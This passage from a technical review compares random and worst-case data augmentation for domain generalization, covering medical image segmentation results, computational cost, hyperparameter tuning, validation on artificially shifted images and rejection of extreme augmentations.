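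The data were also less scarce than the training sizes suggest. The validation set had ten labelled images per class from each source domain, five times as many as the smallest training set. None of the baselines used augmentation, so the comparison did not test the argument that generated images would overwhelm the originals. Geiping and colleagues' results are evidence against that argument, at least where the augmentation suits the data.

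### Random and worst-case changes to a few scans

Few studies directly compare random and worst-case augmentation on small datasets, and the best ones come from medical imaging. The task is usually segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to an organ. The Dice score measures the result as twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

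In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) imitate bias fields, a common fault in MRI scans where an uneven magnetic field makes some parts of an image brighter than others. The program multiplies the image by a smooth field that changes brightness by at most 30%. It starts with a random field and takes one gradient step to increase the difference between the network's predictions for the original and altered images. The network then trains to make the two predictions agree. This does not require labels, so the method can also use unlabelled scans.

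The network had to find the muscle of the left ventricle in scans of 20 people, after training on labelled scans of one or three others. Chen and colleagues repeated the training five times with different people:

| Training | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.293 | 0.544 |
| Random augmentation | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| Random augmentation and worst-case noise | 0.570 | 0.811 |
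| Random augmentation and worst-case bias field | 0.650 | 0.826 |

Random augmentation, which included rotation, scaling, brightness changes and elastic deformation, gave by far the largest gain. The bias field added 0.09 with one person and 0.03 with three. Some of that gain could come from the new kind of change or the extra loss term, neither of which the random baseline had.

To separate these effects in a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 14 healthy people and tested on 4 healthy people and 80 with heart disease. The average score was 0.841 with the usual random augmentation, 0.852 with random bias fields and the same extra loss term, and 0.868 with worst-case bias fields. Searching for the worst-case fields thus accounted for 0.016 of the total gain of 0.027. Because most of the test patients had diseases absent from the training data, this is also modest evidence that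 the search helps when the population changes.

The group's follow-up, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), offers the cleanest comparison. Its method, AdvChain, draws a random chain from four types of change (noise, bias fields, rotation with shifting and scaling, and smooth deformation) and then takes one gradient step on their settings. The control omits that step and is otherwise the same. With three labelled people, plus 25 unlabelled ones for the heart and 11 for the prostate, the Dice scores were:

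| Type of change | Heart, random | Heart, worst case | Prostate, random | Prostate, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.588 | 0.621 |
| Bias field | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.609 | 0.612 |
| Rotation, shifting and scaling | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| Deformation | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| Random chain | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.649 |

Searching for the worst case did better than standard augmentation in all ten comparisons, by an average of about 0.018. The advantage was greater when labels were scarcer. Without any unlabelled scans, the search raised the heart score from 0.428 to 0.473 with one labelled person and from 0.739 to 0.768 with three. For the prostate, the gain was 0.013 with three labelled people and 0.007 with eleven.

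AdvST lacks this control, and the search did better with it. But the gains are small, the prostate test set contained only six people, and the test scans came from the same datasets as the training scans. The experiments therefore show that a search can make better use of a few labels, but they don't test whether it prepares a network for another hospital's scanner.

In *SegMatch*, a study of surgical instrument segmentation, removing worst-case augmentation while keeping the hand-chosen changes lowered the Dice score by 3.1 percentage points. Also removing the strong hand-chosen changes lowered it by another 5.1 points. The network had 17,000 unlabelled images as well, so only labels were scarce. In *Semi-supervised Task-driven Data Augmentation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020), a generative model learns the augmentations, with no search for the worst case. Training on 10 labelled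 scans with these augmentations gave about the same accuracy as training on 40 with random augmentation. The difference shrank as labels increased, which suggests that random changes are less wasteful when the real scans already show much of the natural variation.

Spanos, Arsenos and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Style Image Transformations for Domain Generalization in Medical Images*, did test on unseen domains. They trained networks to find the prostate in one MRI collection, which has 32 patients in total, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. Their own method, CompStyle, mixes standard augmentation and fractal patterns into the images and then searches for difficult styles. The average Dice scores on the six datasets, multiplied by 100, were:

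| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.9 | 70.5 |
| Random convolutions | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| Worst-case noise | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| Worst-case bias field | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| CompStyle | 78.4 | 83.9 |

(Two of these averages differ from the printed ones, 58.6 for the smaller baseline and 74.0 for the bias field on the larger network, which do not match the six individual scores.)

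Random convolutions did better than worst-case noise on the smaller network and worse on the larger one, where both did worse than the baseline. The bias field helped both networks, probably because uneven brightness is a real difference between scans. The comparison did not include a random bias field, so the search may contribute little to the bias field's lead over random convolutions. CompStyle's lead is also somewhat uncertain, because Spanos and colleagues report the best result from their framework.

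The results also differ widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. With the larger network, random convolutions scored 84.1 on the first four datasets, close to the bias field's 85.6 and well above the baseline's 79.2. On the other two, they scored only 34.9, against 51.3 for the bias field and 53.3 for the baseline.

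## What each approach costs in computation, tuning and familiar-domain accuracy

The searches that beat random augmentation on small sets of scans take one gradient step per scan, but those on the image benchmarks take many more. ADA takes 15 steps per image on Digits, and AdvST takes up to 20 on Digits and up to 50 on PACS and DomainNet. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step on one image.

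### Counting passes through the network

Zheng and colleagues give the cost of one AdvST epoch as

$$N_B\, C_\mu + T_{\max}\, N_B\, C_G,$$

where $N_B$ is the number of batches, $C_\mu$ the cost of updating the network on one batch, $T_{\max}$ the number of search steps, and $C_G$ the cost of one search step on one batch. The two costs are about equal, because both require a gradient through the whole network. Training therefore costs about $1 + T_{\max}$ times as much as ordinary training on the same number of images, which is 21 times on Digits and 51 times on PACS.

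These are upper limits because the program ends a search early if a step changes the loss by less than 0.1. A search step also doesn't need gradients for the network's weights, which take roughly a third of the computation in an ordinary update. Skipping them would reduce the factor of 21 to about 14. Zheng and colleagues also suggest searching on several batches in parallel, which would shorten training time but not reduce the total computation.

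ADA needs much less computation than AdvST because it searches only a few times. Three rounds of 15 steps on 10,000 digits take 450,000 passes, slightly fewer than 50 ordinary epochs on the same digits. AdvST searches after every one of its 50 epochs and can take 10 million passes. However, ADA's ensemble of seven networks takes seven times as much computation to train as a single network, and every prediction takes seven passes. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, the ensemble was only 1.2 points more accurate than a single ADA network.

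BiSDG requires an intermediate amount of computation. For each batch, Heidari and colleagues' algorithm uses one pass on the original images, five on the surrogate domains and two more to approximate a second derivative. The search for small worst-case movements requires further computation beyond these eight passes.

The benchmark tables do not adjust for these differences. AdvST's maximum computation budget on Digits would be enough to train 21 networks with random augmentation, or one network for 21 times as long. Longer training might not help, but without a comparison at equal computation it is hard to say whether AdvST's lead justifies the extra computation.

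### Storing the altered images

Each round of ADA adds as many altered images as the original dataset contains, so after $K$ rounds the dataset is $K+1$ times its original size. This is manageable for three rounds on small digit images, but not for a method that searches for new altered images after every epoch. At one byte per colour value, the 1,499 PACS photographs take up about 0.23 gigabytes once resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Fifty altered copies would take about 11 gigabytes, and fifty copies of DomainNet's photographs would take far more.

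AdvST keeps only the latest two to five sets of altered images, which limits the altered PACS photographs to about 1.1 gigabytes. The older images were worst cases for an earlier version of the network, so deleting them probably loses little. Random augmentation can create each image just before the network trains on it and delete it afterwards.

### Cheaper alternatives and measured times

Cho and Chunara describe the extra computation for random augmentation as minimal, because choosing a transformation doesn't require a pass through the network. The CPU can often alter the next batch while the GPU trains on the current one.

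The gradient penalty in DRO-Augment also avoids a repeated search. The program calculates how the loss changes with the pixels, then differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. This typically takes as much computation as a few ordinary passes through the network. Hu and colleagues report about 0.019 hours (68 seconds) per epoch on CIFAR with two graphics processors, or 3.8 hours for 200 epochs. They call the added time small but don't report the training time without the penalty.

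The penalty takes less computation than the search, but the theorem behind it assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it supports replacing the search only for small shifts. A developer who wants images far from the source still needs a search or a list of transformations.

Direct measurements of training time are rare. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports times for 1,000 training steps on brain-tumour scans, using one graphics processor. Its method, MaskGen, adds a forward pass through a frozen pretrained model and took 25.8% longer than ERM. A competing method, GIN+IPA, took about 5.5 times as long as ERM. GIN+IPA alters scans with small, randomly weighted networks and does not search for a worst case, so random augmentation can also slow training substantially, at least on three-dimensional scans.

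### Choosing a penalty for an unknown domain

The computation required is predictable, but the penalty $\gamma$ is hard to tune. Its best value depends on how far the unseen domain is from the source, and Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot properly cross-validate it. Developers usually hold out some source images and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on them. Because ERM already trains for the distribution those images come from, this procedure tends to select settings that allow only small shifts or none.

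The test also leaves little room for the methods to differ, because ERM already classifies 98.5% of new PACS photographs correctly. AdvST classifies 99.7% correctly, a lead of 1.2 points. On the unseen styles, AdvST leads by roughly 22 to 31 points, depending on which published ERM score one uses.

*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) compares ERM with five methods designed for unseen domains. Accuracy on held-out source images had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on the unseen domains. A developer who relied on held-out source accuracy would have rejected most of the methods that worked.

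ADA's ensemble avoids choosing a single penalty by training several networks with different ones. Zheng and colleagues argue that the choice hardly matters, since AdvST's accuracy changed by less than 2 points when they varied the penalty. They also say they did not specifically tune their settings.

However, some of AdvST's other settings vary widely between datasets. The step size of the search is 0.2 on Digits and 5 on PACS. The weight of the entropy term in training is 10 on Digits, 0.1 on PACS and 0.01 on OfficeHome. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values, and a developer with a new dataset would have to find their own. Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of the penalty on the target domains, so a developer cannot be sure that it will have a similar effect on a new domain.

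BiSDG is more sensitive to tuning. Its accuracy on SYN fell only slightly when Heidari and colleagues used more than the optimal number of surrogate domains, but it fell faster when they raised the weight of the worst-case penalty above its best value of 0.5.

### Random augmentation needs settings too

Even TrivialAugment, which removes RandAugment's two settings, leaves someone to decide how far its strengths can range. Source data can be misleading here as well, as Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, found on five benchmarks. They trained on all but one domain of each benchmark and tested on the remaining one. The table compares this with accuracy on new images from the training domains, averaged over the benchmarks:

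| Augmentation | Familiar domains (%) | Unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment, usual wide range | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| RandAugment | 84.2 | 64.3 |
| TrivialAugment, wider range | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| AutoAugment | 83.9 | 64.9 |

The two policies with the highest accuracy on familiar domains had the lowest accuracy on unseen ones. Choosing the wrong policy would have lowered accuracy on unseen domains by less than a percentage point. The loss could be larger with a single training domain, because unseen domains may differ much more from it.

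### Validating on artificially shifted images

Efthymiadis and colleagues propose that developers choose the setting with the highest accuracy on altered validation images. They use 76 transformations in ten groups, such as blurs and colour changes. Each image gets ten altered versions, each made with one transformation picked at random from a different group.

The transformations used for validation must differ from those used in training, or validation will favour models already trained on those changes. Efthymiadis and colleagues train one network with half of the ten transformation groups and validate it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. After choosing the settings, they train a final network with all ten groups. When they skipped this separation, validation overestimated the accuracy of methods trained on the validation transformations.

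Tests of the procedure on seven combinations of dataset and network involved training more than 4,500 networks. On average, the models it selected reached over 98% of the accuracy of those a developer would have picked using the test data. In the comparison with published methods, validating on altered images instead of ordinary ones raised test accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and by 7.3 points on a smaller version of DomainNet. The benefit was much smaller for tuning a single setting, with a gain of 1.0 point for the learning rate, which ordinary validation already handles fairly well.

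Their own recognition method uses neither target data nor a worst-case search. It trains on randomly altered images and on drawings of their edges, then combines the predictions for each image and its edge drawing. With settings chosen on altered source images, it scored 82.6% on Digits and 65.9% on PACS. BiSDG scored 82.7% and 65.3%, with settings that did best on one of the test collections. Edge drawings suit PACS especially well, since one of its unseen domains consists of sketches.

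Comparing five settings with this procedure takes ten training runs plus a final one. If each run uses AdvST's 20-step search, the total could reach 231 times the computation of one ordinary run.

It is also unclear how well the procedure would choose a DRO penalty. Efthymiadis and colleagues did not include ADA or AdvST, and their artificial shifts are again changes that people devised. Such a test may favour methods trained on similar changes over methods that search among pixels, even for a domain where the pixel search would help.

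Small datasets make every kind of validation less reliable. With 100 held-out images and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 4 points, twice the largest effect of AdvST's penalty. Altering each image ten times does not provide 1,000 independent images, because the ten versions still show the same object. Holding out images for validation also leaves fewer for training, which is a serious problem for a hospital with three labelled scans.

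### The disputed loss on USPS

Volpi and colleagues suspect that preparing for distant domains may reduce accuracy on nearby ones. ERM scored 78.9% on USPS, whose digits resemble MNIST's. They tried ADA with 44 combinations of penalty and number of rounds, and all scored lower, between 75.8% and 78.8%, with an average of 77.5%. They attribute this to the search moving towards difficult images and never exploring the area close to MNIST where USPS lies.

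In later tables, ADA scores 77.3% and ERM 76.9%, so ADA's earlier loss relative to ERM becomes a small gain. The change comes from ERM, which scores 2 points less than before, while ADA's score is well within its original range. Efthymiadis and colleagues list another figure for ERM, 78.2%. The reported ERM baselines therefore vary by more than the disputed difference between ADA and ERM.

The 44 results are weaker evidence of a loss than they appear, because they all rely on the same baseline. If that baseline was high by chance, all 44 comparisons are biased towards showing a loss. A small loss on USPS is plausible, but these experiments do not establish one.

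USPS is also an unseen domain, though it is similar to the source domain. On new images from the source domain itself, AdvST did slightly better than ERM on PACS photographs, MNIST (99.0% against 98.8%) and DomainNet photographs (76.7% against 76.0%). AdvST's additional loss terms may have contributed to these gains. Searching among plausible transformations does not have to reduce accuracy on the familiar domain, at least on these benchmarks.

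### How a large radius makes a model overcautious

A simple example shows why the radius still matters. Half of the training examples lie at $x = 1$ and have the label $+1$, and the other half lie at $x = -1$ and have the label $-1$. For a logistic model with one weight, $\theta \ge 0$, DRO with plain distance as the cost again adds $\rho$ times the size of the weight to the ordinary loss, which gives

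$$\log(1+e^{-\theta}) + \rho\,\theta.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho = 1/(1+e^{\theta})$. The probability that the model gives to the correct label is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} = 1-\rho \qquad \text{for } \rho < \tfrac12.$$

As the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.4, the model's confidence on familiar examples falls from 99% to 60%, even though the two classes never overlap in the training data. At a radius of 0.5 or more, the best weight is zero, so the model gives each label a probability of 50% whatever the input.

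Accuracy in this example stays perfect until the radius reaches 0.5, and only the confidence falls. A real network uses many features, and as the radius grows it may give up useful ones that are easy to disturb, so accuracy on the familiar domain can fall much earlier. Zheng and colleagues limit the distance in AdvST for a similar reason, to avoid preparing the model for noisy distributions from which it can't learn anything.

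### Rejecting extreme random changes

Random augmentation can do similar harm if it changes images too much. A model trained on many unrecognisable images that keep their original labels has to fit noise or become less confident. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, extending TrivialAugment's range raised accuracy on unseen domains by 0.3 points but lowered it on familiar ones by 0.4.

To keep the useful strong changes, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues make two versions of each image. The weak version has only a flip, a crop and a slight change of colour, and the strong version has an additional transformation from the wider range. The program trains on the strong version only if its reward is at least as high as that of the weak one. In the variant that needs no domain labels, the reward for an altered image $\tilde x$ is

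$$R(\tilde x) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\theta;(\tilde x,y)) - \lambda\,\ell(\bar\theta;(\tilde x,y)),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a running average of the network's weights. The first term favours images that the current network finds difficult. The second counts against images that the averaged network, which is usually more reliable, also finds difficult.

For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and both networks have a loss of 0.2 on the weak version, so its reward is 0. A strong version with losses of 1.5 for the current network and 0.8 for the averaged one has a reward of 0.35, and the program accepts it. An unrecognisable version with losses of 3.0 and 3.4 has a reward of −0.2, and the program rejects it.

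With $\lambda = 0.2$, however, the unrecognisable version would have a reward of 1.72 and the weak version 0.12, so the program would accept the unrecognisable one. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the rule becomes a worst-case search between two candidates. The second term therefore serves a similar purpose to the distance penalty in DRO, and the developer again has to choose a setting. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried three values and chose one by its accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

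With rejection, the wider range reached 65.2% on unseen domains and 84.5% on familiar ones. Rejection restored the familiar-domain accuracy lost by widening the range, but added only 0.2 points on unseen domains, which could be chance. Using the averaged network for the final predictions raised unseen-domain accuracy by a further 1.8 points, to 67.0%, and familiar-domain accuracy to 85.6%. Rejection adds little computation because comparing the two versions takes a few extra forward passes and no additional gradients.

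On PACS, the program chose strong changes 45% of the time when photographs were the unseen domain and 62% when sketches were. It has no access to the unseen domain, so the difference must come from the images it trains on. A single strength for every dataset would not account for this difference, and a developer who sets the strength by hand may need to choose it again whenever the source data change.
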